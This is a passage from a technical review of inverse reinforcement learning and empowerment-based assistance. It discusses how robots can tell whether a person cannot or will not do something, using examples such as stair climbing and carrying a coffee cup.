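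The greedy planner considers only the next reward, so it is a poor model of an able person in tasks with many steps. A perfectly rational planner can replace it. If the reward is 1 for each step of the observed behavior and 0 for any departure from it, a rational person will behave exactly as observed. So any behavior, however limited, is compatible with a person who could have reached every goal the environment allows.

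Preferring simple explanations does not break this tie, because the indifferent and greedy planners both belong to the degenerate pairs, so both explanations are about as short as possible. This holds whether or not the conjecture about the true explanation is correct. Few people are indifferent planners in everything they do, but a woman who cannot climb stairs is one in that respect, since she will stay on the ground floor whatever she wants.

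*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof, again about preferences, that gives a minimum for the helper's worst-case error rate. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same record but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only the record will choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two actions can't add up to more than 1, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time. For the woman on the ground floor, the two actions could be installing a stair lift and leaving the staircase alone. A reliable statement from her, an intervention, or a justified assumption could lower the helper's worst-case error rate.

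Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has complete knowledge of the environment, so their observer would know that door 3 is heavy if its weight counts as part of the environment rather than the planner. But a real observer usually learns what an action leads to by seeing someone take it, and has never seen this person push door 3.

### What watching in more environments can fix

Long before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, researchers knew that behavior leaves rewards uncertain, but the problem they had identified was milder. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides it into two parts. *Representational* ambiguity exists because adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the best behavior unchanged. *Experimental* ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few environments, and an observer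 can remove it by watching an optimal agent in enough well-chosen ones.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much a second environment adds. They assume a person who values reward but also keeps their choices somewhat varied, with a known weight λ on variety. Such a person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, applied to long-run values. In a single environment, the reward functions f that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

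$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

T gives the probability of each next state, γ is the discount factor, and v(s) is the long-run value of being in state s. Whatever v the observer chooses, some reward function fits. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n unknowns remain.

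This ambiguity is between present and future rewards. A man who often climbs to his attic may enjoy the climb or the view. If he keeps climbing after a builder bricks up the window, the view was probably not the reason. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the rewards up to a constant. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a proof that a reward function learned from suitably varied environments can be usable in new ones even when it is not fully determined.

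These proofs assume that the observer knows the planner, meaning that the observer knows λ and that the man responds to every environment by the same rule. If the planner could be anything, the man could respond arbitrarily to each new environment, and Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity would remain.

The person in Cao and colleagues' theory also takes every available action with some positive probability. If that person never used an option during endless observation, it must have been unavailable, so the conclusion of inability follows from the theory's assumption. In a finite record, the estimated probability of an unused option is close to zero. As that estimate approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does the inferred reward.

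Representational ambiguity is harmless for learning what people prefer, but it matters for measuring ability. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, notes that rescaling rewards has no visible effect if the noise in people's choices is also rescaled. A person with strong wants and unreliable choices can therefore behave exactly like a person with weaker wants and more reliable choices, in every environment. In the hallway, a preference of 1 for the favorite room with β = 2 gives the same behavior as a preference of ½ with β = 4. But the goal-counting measure fixes the value of reaching a goal at 1 and uses β to predict success, so with ζ = 2 it gives the first person 1.02 bits and the second 1.85.

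Limits on what a person may do can also hide what they want. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with one state and two actions, in which a constraint allows the second action at most three-quarters of the time. Once the person reaches that limit, wanting the action more does not change their behavior. Suppose a physiotherapist lets a patient use the stairs on at most three days out of four, and the patient uses them that often. A patient with no limit would also climb on three-quarters of days if β times the advantage of climbing were ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who didn't know about the physiotherapist's limit could not tell the two patients apart.

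### Assumptions that break the tie

**Near-rationality.** Assuming that people mostly do what is best for them makes it possible to rule out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much this assumption contributes. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrators moving around a grid, some short-sighted, overconfident or erratic. A neural network then had to learn the demonstrators' planner, on the assumption that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar grids. The score is the reward from planning perfectly with the inferred wants, as a share of the maximum.

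| What the observer assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, starting from a near-rational one | 86.4% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known wants | 89.5% |
| Planner and wants learned together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows what we would expect from the theorem. More surprisingly, when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, the network with no near-rational start predicted 72 percent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64 percent for the network that started from near-rationality. So a model can predict a person's behavior well and still be useless for working out what they want, and the same could be true of ability.

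The learned planners were also inexact. For an optimal demonstrator, a method using an exact planner scored 98 percent, while the network that learned from known wants scored 87 percent. All the demonstrators were programs, so the study doesn't show how well these methods would work with people.

An observer who assumes near-rationality can mistake inability for unwillingness. If the observer assumes that a person chooses well among all four doors, the observer will conclude that the person dislikes the three they never use, and will credit the person with 2 bits. The observer would judge someone too weak to open those three doors the same way.

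More recent work relaxes the assumption but does not drop it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who begin badly and improve with practice. They prove guarantees for inferring what such a person wants in some settings and show that no guarantee is possible in others. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends reward inference to games with several players, but still requires some of them to be approximately optimal.

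**Known limits or known wants.** If a doctor has measured what a woman's legs can do, her behavior becomes evidence of what she wants. Behavior can also be evidence of ability when we already know what the person wants. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (*More Than Irrational*, 2025) inferred a simulated person's memory from their movements in a T-shaped maze. The person had to look at an object in a side room, remember it, and walk to the matching end of the maze. Simulated people with poor memory went back to check. After 100 steps, the estimated rate of forgetting was off by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

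Zhu and colleagues had told their program the person's reward, the layout of the maze and the way memory decays, so it only had to infer the forgetting rate. Rates of 0.4 and 0.6 were still hard to tell apart for a while. A simulated person with no memory didn't look at the object and turned left or right at random. An observer who didn't know the reward could mistake this person for someone who doesn't care which end they reach.

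If we know how a person is irrational, their choices can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational person's choices would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole no matter where the larger of two rewards is, so their choice does not reveal which reward they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to get the larger reward, which reveals the preference.

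An observer who is wrong about a person's limits can also be wrong about what the person wants. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistaken assumptions still lead to correct conclusions about wants. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality will correctly identify the best behavior as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no such margin for error. None of the standard models can guarantee a correct answer if the observer is wrong about what actions lead to, for instance by believing that a jammed door opens.

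This last result requires exact agreement about the best behavior. Skalse and Abate expect slight errors about the environment to do only slight damage, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that even mild errors in the model of behavior can invalidate guarantees, and believing that a frail person can open a heavy door is more than a mild error.

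**Wants shared across people.** Suppose 90 percent of people who are known to climb stairs easily, and who live in similar houses, go upstairs at least once a month. If the woman could climb and had the same wants as they do, she would have a 10 percent chance of staying downstairs all month. A neighbor who started with even odds, then saw her stay downstairs all month, would be 91 percent confident that she can't climb. But the comparison is misleading if her bedroom is on the ground floor and theirs are upstairs. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns of the opposite mistake, in which a modeler infers that people stay at home because they prefer to, when in fact they have children to look after or no transport they can use.

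**Behavior under varied incentives.** An observer can also watch what happens when the unused option becomes more attractive or the usual one less so. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies this approach to attention, which limits how much people find out before they choose. If an agent faces different rewards in several environments and responds rationally, an observer can use a set of inequalities to find a range of possible values for both the agent's preferences and the burden of attention.

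Someone could block door 1 in the hallway. If the person then walks through door 3, they could already open it, provided that blocking door 1 did not make door 3 lighter. If they stay in the hallway, door 3 may be too heavy for them, or room 3 may still not be worth the walk.

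## Does empowerment avoid inferring goals?

Researchers who want robots to empower people often present empowerment as a way to help people without inferring what they want. Ellis and colleagues write that their kind of assistance does not even try to infer the human's goal, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* makes a similar claim in its title. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as knowledge of goals. An assistant might use a person's actual goal, such as fetching a book from upstairs this afternoon. It might use the range of goals the person could have, such as being in any room of the house. Or it might use a goal-conditioned policy, which describes what the person would do for each of those goals.

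None of the main proposals gives the assistant the person's actual goal. They differ in how they handle the rest.

| Proposal | Range of possible goals | How the person would act for each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Every end state the robot can tell apart | No model; the robot assumes the person can make every move on a list |
| Myers and colleagues | The states that the person's present behavior leads to | No model; actual behavior takes its place |
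| Ellis and colleagues | The programs that people write | No separate model; a language model predicts the next text |
| Heitzig and Potham | A set of goals that covers every state | The designers supply a model |

Only Heitzig and Potham need a goal-conditioned policy, and their paper does not cover how to train the robot's world model. In their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, they deliberately make the human model unrealistic in one respect, which is that the modeled person expects the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. They include this assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make promises.

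The robot also has to predict what people will do, since its score depends on future states. The earlier paper's formulas average a person's behavior over the goals they might have. This amounts to a belief about how common each goal is, though the robot never revises it after watching someone. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give a person the means to harm themselves only if it believes the person most probably won't use them that way. It is hard to see how a robot could form that belief without some view of what the person wants.

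### How goals return in the estimation

One can object that the goal-conditioned policy brings back the problem empowerment was supposed to avoid. The argument below is a reconstruction and doesn't appear in this form in any of the proposals in the table.

1. Measuring a person's power requires knowing how they would fare with goals they do not now have.
2. Observation shows behavior only under the goals they do have.
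3. To learn from that behavior how the person acts for each goal, someone must sort it by goal.
4. Sorting it requires knowing or inferring which goal the person had at the time.
5. Goal inference therefore returns when someone estimates the person's power, although it is absent from the robot's objective.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, support much of this. They point out that capability covers goals people may not have, so a robot that computes it must model how people would pursue those goals. They add that such counterfactual capabilities can't be estimated from a log of behavior.

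They do propose a quantity that one can estimate from a log, but only with the person's goals written in. Suppose someone cuts the log into windows, and in each window the person pursues one of N equally likely goals. Let P be the share of windows in which the person attains the goal they were pursuing, and K the average number of goals attained per window, whether the person intended them or not. Then the person's path reveals at least this many bits about their goal:

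$$d = P \log_2 \frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

Suppose a person in the hallway with four doors ends up in each room equally often, with N = 4 and K = 1. If they always enter the room they wanted, P is 1 and the formula gives 2 bits. If they pick rooms without regard to their goal, P is 1/4 and the formula gives zero. If someone has swapped the signs on the doors so that the person always enters a wrong room, P is 0 and the formula gives 0.42 bits. The list of rooms entered can be the same in all three cases, so calculating P requires knowing which room the person wanted each time.

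The second step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because people have many goals over a year. A long log may include times when the woman wanted to be in each room on the ground floor. But if she never wanted to go upstairs, the log won't show whether she would use the staircase if she did.

The conclusion is also fairly narrow. Whoever learned the model from behavior needed information about goals, either the woman's or other people's, but the robot doesn't necessarily have to guess what she wants this afternoon. A company might collect that information in a laboratory, and the robot in her house might then never form a belief about her goals in particular.

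Still, a robot with a person's goal-conditioned policy could infer their goals with little extra work. Take the person from earlier who reaches the intended room 71 percent of the time and otherwise enters one of the other three at random. If all four rooms are equally likely goals and the robot sees this person enter room 3, Bayes' rule gives a 71 percent probability that they wanted room 3. Heitzig and Potham designed their robot not to make this calculation. That may be wise, but the designers still face the hard part, learning how behavior depends on goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behavior determines neither the goal-conditioned policy nor the actual goals.

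### Replies to the objection

A designer could measure the person's body and surroundings instead of interpreting what the person does. The model of ability in *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) suits this approach because it treats what a person can do as depending on their resources, their society and their own characteristics. Strong legs, for example, let someone use a two-storey house as safe shelter. If an engineer knows how much force a door requires and how hard the person can push, the engineer can judge whether the person can open it without knowing whether they want to.

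This is a good answer for heavy doors and steep stairs. It is less convincing when success depends on memory, planning or confidence, because it is much harder to calculate from measurements whether someone would manage a tax return. Even a strength test usually depends on effort, and a physiotherapist who asks the woman to push as hard as she can has to assume she did.

A designer could also use data from many people who have said what they were trying to do. The behavior can then be sorted by goal without inferring it. But the designer must assume that the statements are accurate and that the woman resembles the people in the data. Suppose 100 women of her age try to climb a staircase, and 80 succeed. A robot that knows only this might set each woman's capability to get upstairs at 0.8. With two goals, upstairs and downstairs, and ζ = 2, each woman would have log₂ 1.64, or 0.71 bits of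 power, and a stair lift would appear to add 0.29 bits for each of them. It would actually add one bit for the 20 who failed and nothing for the 80 who succeeded. The women who agreed to try may also have been fitter than those who didn't.

Language models learn from many people without any such statements. In Ellis and colleagues' method, nobody labels the programmer's goal, but the model has to pick up on the purpose of the writing to predict it well. Suppose half of the programmers who write a certain opening go on to sort a list from smallest to largest, and half sort it from largest to smallest. A good model gives each continuation a probability of 50 percent. If an earlier comment mentions wanting the largest items first, the probability of that continuation might rise to 95 percent. With the 80 percent threshold from the simulated tests, the assistant would stop in the first situation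 and write the code in the second. In effect, it has inferred what the programmer wants, though nothing in the training procedure represents a goal. The model also predicts what the programmer *would* write, which may be much less than what they could write.

An assistant can also ask the person to attempt something. Because the request supplies the goal, asking deals directly with the problem of sorting behavior, provided that the person adopts the goal and really tries. Suppose the neighbor, starting again from even odds, asks the woman to come upstairs and look at a leak. If she comes, she can climb. If she stays down, the neighbor has to consider how likely she would have been to agree if she were able. If she would have agreed 70 percent of the time, her staying down raises the probability that she is unable to 77 percent, whereas fifty days of watching raised it only to 58. If she would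 have agreed 10 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 53. The neighbor therefore still needs to know something about what she wants, but only how she would feel about one request.

Asking gives up some of the convenience that made empowerment attractive. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that did not need to interrupt people with questions, and asking someone to climb the stairs interrupts them more than asking about code.

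Myers and colleagues compute effective empowerment from what people actually do, so they don't need to estimate how someone would pursue a goal they don't have. Behavior still carries information about goals, because people mostly head for states they want, but the robot never has to separate wants from abilities. This approach assumes that options people don't use can be left out of the calculation.

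That assumption is easy to overlook. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and claims that the agent with the key has higher effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. By Myers and colleagues' definition, this is true only if the agent sometimes leaves, because a key it never uses adds nothing to its score, just as the unused doors in the hallway add nothing.

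### Deciding which outcomes count

A designer with a perfect goal-conditioned policy would still have to decide which differences between outcomes count as control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust lies. They construct a case in which a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot can activate only one of two sets of controls. One is a board of seven switches that has no effect on any of the goals. The other lets the person attain whichever goal they have. The channel capacity is 9 bits with the board and about 3.7 bits with the useful controls. A robot that maximized capacity would therefore choose the board, and the person could attain none of the four goals.

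The example is artificial, but it shows that more influence doesn't necessarily help anyone get what they want. The switches are worthless only because the researchers stipulated that none of the four goals involves them. In a real house, someone would have to judge whether the switches mattered to the person's goals.

A measure that counts attainable goals makes the list of goals explicit, and the result can depend heavily on how the designer draws up that list. Suppose the woman can't climb stairs. If the list contains only "upstairs" and "downstairs", she has 0 bits of power, and a stair lift would give her 1 bit. If the list instead names each of the four ground-floor rooms but keeps upstairs as a single goal, she has 2 bits, and the lift adds only 0.32.

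Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and warn that some goals may come in more variations than others or be much broader. As one alternative, they consider treating every possible state as a goal. Whoever chooses how finely the model describes the world then decides what counts as a goal. If the model tracked dust, for example, different arrangements of dust would count as different goals.

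London and Heidari would count only what is relevant to some plausible life plan. They add a basic minimum in separate areas of life, and they argue that helping people with trivial goals is not a meaningful benefit. This fits ordinary judgments about the stairs and the dust better than counting states does. Heitzig and Potham object that such approaches require a deep understanding of meaning, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. London and Heidari don't currently intend their model for automated use. Their answer also openly relies on knowledge of human goals in general, because whether a life plan is plausible depends on what people might reasonably want.

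People also give up options when they act on their goals. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation. An assistant that maximized the family's options might work against that decision, and Myers and colleagues agree that this would be wrong. The child reduces the family's control if one counts only destinations, but may not if one also counts what parents can do with a child.

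Heitzig and Potham's analysis of irreversible orders suggests a partial answer. Carrying out such an order removes the person's chance to change their mind, so their robot has a reason to delay. But it should eventually obey, because a person cannot attain a goal that the robot always blocks. In one of their calculations, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, and the robot asks for confirmation once before acting. Such a robot could respect the family's decision if having a child was on its list of goals and it had committed itself in advance. If it compared only the options left afterward, it might keep putting the family off.

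### The case for using a range of goals

The best argument for empowerment is that a rough range of possible goals may be easier to get right than one person's present goal. A person's goal can change within an hour, but a list of what people tend to want at home will probably still be accurate next month. Heitzig and Potham expect that designers could build such a list mostly from statistical data, without information about the particular person.

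Mistakes in the list may also do less damage. A robot that clears a hallway because people might want to reach any of twenty rooms will probably also help someone who wants a twenty-first. A robot that acts on one wrong guess may block the right room, as happened in Du and colleagues' experiment. The damage from wrong guesses varies, though. When the blocks trapped the simulated person in a corner instead of the center, the robot that considered two wrong goals still succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the one that used empowerment.

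This is a good reason to prefer a range of goals to a single guess. But it helps little in determining the goal-conditioned policy, because two neighbors may want the same things from their houses when only one of them can climb the stairs. General statistics can supply the list of rooms, but someone still has to find out whether the woman's knees let her climb the stairs.

Heitzig and Potham also mention a middle course, in which the robot starts without knowing a person's goals and gradually learns them. It would weight each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it, and the designers could adjust how quickly the weights change. Du and colleagues also suggest combining the two kinds of assistance.

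Such a robot could still go wrong if it learned about goals and ability separately. Suppose it assumes that the woman can climb, watches her stay downstairs, and lowers the weight on upstairs from 50 percent to 5. A physiotherapist then reports that she can't climb. With equal weights, a stair lift would have been worth 1 bit to her, but with the new weights it is worth only 0.07. The robot would have to undo its conclusion about what she wants, because she would have stayed downstairs whatever she wanted.

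A more careful robot would consider together whether the woman can climb the stairs and whether she wants to be upstairs. Suppose it starts with all four combinations equally likely. If she always goes upstairs when she wants to and can, staying downstairs rules out only the possibility that she is able to climb and wants to be upstairs. The other three remain equally likely, so there is a two-in-three chance that she can't climb and a one-in-three chance that she wants to be upstairs, and watching her stay downstairs for a year wouldn't change those odds.

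## What robots learn when they misjudge a person's choices

A robot that learns from demonstrations has to assume what else the person could have shown it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) warn in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that this assumption may be wrong, and Jonnavittula and Losey studied what the robot learns when it is wrong.

### The coffee cup

In one example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. Keeping the cup level requires coordinating all of the arm's many joints. The person wants to keep it level but lacks the skill, and spills at least 75 percent of the coffee every time. The robot has to choose between two reward functions, one that favors keeping the coffee in the cup and one that favors spilling it.

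Call a demonstrated movement ξ, the set of all demonstrations D, and the robot's guess at the person's choice set C<sub>R</sub>. The robot starts with a probability P(r) for each reward function r and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b(r) \propto P(r) \prod_{\xi \in D} \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in C_R} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))}$$

The fraction's numerator depends only on what the person did, while its denominator sums over the choice set, which is everything the robot thinks the person could have done. A demonstration is evidence for a reward function only if it scores well under that function compared with those alternatives.

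Suppose the two reward functions are the share of coffee kept and the share spilled, the robot initially considers them equally likely, and β = 5. The person gives one demonstration and spills 75 percent of the coffee.

| Amounts the robot thinks the person could have spilled | Probability that the person wants to keep the coffee |
|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (correct) | 78% |
| 75% only | 50% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 8% |

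A person who wanted the coffee would choose to spill 75 percent of it if the only alternative was to empty the cup. But if the person could have spilled any amount, most of the alternatives would have saved more coffee, so the spill looks deliberate. Repeating the demonstration doesn't correct this mistake. After three such demonstrations, a robot that assumes every amount was possible is more than 99.9 percent sure that the person wants coffee spilled.

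### Assuming too much or too little

Jonnavittula and Losey proved some general results under the strong assumptions that the person is perfectly rational (β is infinite), that the robot's assumed choice set contains whatever the person demonstrated, and that no two movements have the same reward. Each demonstration then either fits a reward function or rules it out.

A robot that overestimates a person's abilities includes movements the person can't make in the set of options it thinks they chose from. If one of those movements would have served the person's real goal better than what they did, the robot rules that goal out, and in the worst case it becomes certain of a wrong one. A robot that underestimates the person leaves out movements they can make. It never rules out the real goal, because the person's best option is still the best of those that remain. In the worst case, the set contains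 only the demonstrated movement, which fits every goal equally well, so the robot learns nothing.

Jonnavittula and Losey conclude that underestimating is the safer error, but their guarantee depends on the person being perfectly rational. A robot that underestimates someone who sometimes makes mistakes can also learn the wrong goal. Suppose a skilled person is emptying cold coffee into a sink and could spill any of the five amounts. With β = 5, they stop at 75 percent about one time in five. A robot that sees this and assumes they could only have spilled 75 or 100 percent will be 78 percent sure that they wanted to keep the coffee.

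### Why waiting does not reveal the choice set

A robot could try to avoid both errors by waiting until the person has shown everything they can do but, as with the stairs, people rarely show the options they don't want. Let n be the number of options, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that the probability of seeing the least wanted option at least once in N demonstrations is at most

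$$1 - \left[\frac{n - 2 + e^{\beta}}{n - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right]^{N}$$

The person is most likely to pick the worst option when one option is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. They then pick it with probability 1/(e<sup>β</sup> + n − 1) on each choice, which gives the formula.

With two options, β = 5 and fifty demonstrations, the robot has the 29 percent chance mentioned earlier of seeing the unwanted option at least once. With β = 10, the chance is about 0.2 percent. For an even chance, the robot would need about 104 demonstrations at β = 5 and about 15,300 at β = 10, which would take nearly 42 years at one a day.

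A larger choice set makes the task harder because the robot has more options to observe. If a person has ten options and wants only one of them, the robot will see on average fewer than three of the other nine in fifty demonstrations at β = 5.

### Tests with simulated and real users

Since waiting fails, Jonnavittula and Losey have the robot build its own choice set from each demonstration. It generates versions that the person could probably also have produced, with small random errors, fewer joystick commands, or steadier commands. The robot then looks for a goal that would explain why the person did better than these sloppier versions. In the coffee example, these versions spill more, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup level.

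They first tested this method on simulated people in four settings. One simulated person steered past lava toward a goal but could see only a short distance. Others reacted slowly while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and one had to guide three race cars but could control only one at a time. Across a range of β values, the method inferred what the simulated person wanted more accurately than a standard method that assumes people can demonstrate anything. The standard method was also overconfident.

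The simulated people roughly followed the behavior model that the robot assumed, but real people may not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that human data differ observably from data generated with such models.

Jonnavittula and Losey then had ten students teach a real robot arm by joystick. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks that the researchers had made impossible to demonstrate properly. The students had to get trash past an obstacle without being able to rotate the robot's hand, stack a marker while the arm jittered, and carry coffee with an arm that tilted whenever it moved sideways. The researchers compared their method with the standard one and with one that considers only small random errors. Their method came closest to the intended goals and produced nearly optimal movements.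 The students also rated it higher in a survey, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

This is good evidence that the method helps people who can't show what they mean. It does not measure how much the method harms people who can, because every participant, real or simulated, faced a limit. A study that included skilled users with good controls would be a fairer test of whether robots should underestimate people in general.

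### Which errors do harm on average

Freedman, Shah and Dragan reached nearly the opposite recommendation in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because the flashy package is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheap peanuts will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

One study classified errors about a person's options by how the robot's assumed choice set differs from the true one, and by whether the best option across both sets was open to the person. For each class, it ran 24 simulations of a person demonstrating a route across a grid containing lava. The study measured regret against a robot that knew the true choice set, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

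| Robot's assumed choice set | Best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, some wrongly added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, some wrongly added | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns any case in which the robot's set is too small into one in which it is too large. If the person would have made the same choice from either set, the swap reverses the sign of the regret but doesn't change its size. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret therefore averages zero when both versions are equally likely. In practice, though, designers don't err equally in both directions. As Jonnavittula and Losey point out, the usual methods assume that people can do everything.

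The last row is by far the worst, with regret as high as 24.7 in one simulation. In this case, the robot thinks the coffee carrier could have spilled 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the coffee but overlooks that they could have emptied the cup. The demonstration then looks like the worst available way of keeping coffee, and the robot's estimate of the probability that the person wants to keep it falls from 8 percent to 2 percent.

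Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large choice set, which makes this worst case less likely. But their numbers can also support Jonnavittula and Losey's case for a small one. If the robot's set is a subset of what the person can do, the result belongs in the first row, where average regret is only 0.04. If the robot assumes that a clumsy person can do everything, the result belongs in the fourth row, where average regret is 0.23. The risk is that a designer aiming for a small set may include something the person can't do while leaving out things they can, which is the situation in the last row. The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, because each class had only 24 simulations and the results varied widely.

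The two papers also disagree about confidence. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, robots that assumed people had too few options tended to be overconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that such robots are too cautious. One likely reason is that the proof assumes people are perfectly rational, while the robots in the simulations allowed for mistakes. Suppose a person with β = 1 spills nothing. A robot that thinks the only alternative was to spill everything will be 73 percent sure that the person wants the coffee. If it also considers the options of spilling 10 or 20 percent, its confidence drops to 66 percent, because an unreliable person's choice between similar options reveals little. Whether a larger set of options makes a robot more or less confident depends on which options the designer adds.

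### Later attempts to allow for limits

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that ignores the person's individual actions and has the robot learn how close each situation is to the goal. The robot can then look for a faster route, using movements the person couldn't make. In one test, people demonstrated how to pick up an object by steering a robot arm with a joystick that moved the arm along one axis at a time. A robot that imitated them took 100 seconds, and one trained with the new method took 12. But the method assumes that demonstrations end at the right goal, so if a person always spilled the coffee, the robot would learn to aim for a spilled cup.

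*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns from demonstrations by people whose goals the designers already know, as does one of the methods Shah and colleagues tested. If enough of those people were as clumsy as a robot's new user, the robot could learn that people who spill a cup often meant to keep it level.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, reverse the coffee problem by assuming the goal is known and inferring the limits. A helper robot watches two other robots carry an object together. One of them has a hidden fault, such as a joint that turns only part of the way. The helper calculates how likely both robots' movements would be under each possible fault. It then replaces the healthy robot and has to carry the object around obstacles with the faulty one.

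The helper succeeded in 63 to 93 percent of the new tasks, depending on the type of robot. A helper that knew the fault succeeded in 70 to 96 percent, and one that ignored the possibility of faults succeeded in 0 to 52 percent. Watching the healthy partner also helped the helper identify the fault. For a pair of arms fixed in place, the identification error after eight demonstrations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.019 when the helper used both robots' movements and 0.043 when it used only the faulty robot's.

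This suggests another source of evidence for the neighbor of the woman who stays downstairs. If the woman's daughter knows about her knees, she may fetch things from upstairs for her, and those trips are evidence that the woman can't climb. This evidence is weaker than in the robots' case, since the daughter may just be kind. The neighbor also lacks three things that Ye and colleagues gave their helper: the goal, a correct model of how the robots choose, and a finite list of possible faults.

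### From learning goals to increasing control

Jonnavittula and Losey's advice to underestimate people does not carry over easily to a robot that tries to increase a person's control. In the coffee example, the robot uses the choice set only to interpret what the person did. If it badly underestimates that set, it stays uncertain and can ask for more guidance. A robot that maximizes control tries to enlarge the choice set itself, so an underestimate can lead directly to a wrong decision.

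If upstairs and downstairs are the only goals, a robot that wrongly thinks the woman can't climb will calculate that a stair lift adds 1 bit to her score, when it adds nothing. A robot that considers only her options would install the lift even if it saw only a 1 percent chance that she needed it, because a lift she doesn't need can't lower her score. To prevent this, its designers would have to add a penalty for needless help.

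Underestimating what a person can do is more dangerous when the robot might take an option away. A robot that needs somewhere to stack boxes might consider the staircase. If it wrongly believes that the person can't climb the stairs, blocking them seems to take nothing from her, although she would lose 1 bit. If it wrongly believes that she can, it just has to put the boxes somewhere else. It would be sensible for the robot to presume that people are able when deciding whether to remove an option, and to weigh both errors when deciding whether to add one.

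Needless help can reduce a person's sense of control. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people to grasp objects with a robot arm that blended their joystick commands with its own. As the robot's share of control rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control of it. When participants could set the robot's share themselves, they chose nearly full assistance in about 20 percent of trials and none in about 5 percent. Most often they left the setting near its starting point in the middle, so these choices are weak evidence of what people prefer. The researchers recruited from the general population and caution that people with disabilities may experience control differently.

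Too much help can also reduce effort. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, describes how patients automatically ease off when a robot guides their movements too firmly. Therapists call this slacking. Many rehabilitation robots therefore help only as much as the patient needs. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis in which patients who slacked more also recovered less. This correlation among people in therapy fits the earlier worry about lost practice, but the patients who slacked more may have differed in other ways. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) adds that someone who relies on a robot may suddenly become less capable or confident when it is withdrawn.

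*Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) points out that too little help can also leave people less independent, because they can't finish what they start. The robot in *Smart Help* (2024) estimates what a person is trying to do and which parts they can manage, and helps only with the parts they can't. This is an attractive compromise, but it depends on the robot estimating the person's ability correctly.

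Help can also remove the evidence that would correct a mistaken estimate. Suppose the woman used to climb the stairs whenever she needed something, and the robot installs a lift anyway. If she now prefers the lift as strongly as she preferred staying downstairs in the earlier calculation, there is again a 71 percent chance that the robot won't see her climb the stairs even once in fifty trips. It would then have no reason to doubt that she needed the lift.

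## Experiments on how infants, animals and adults tell "cannot" from "will not"

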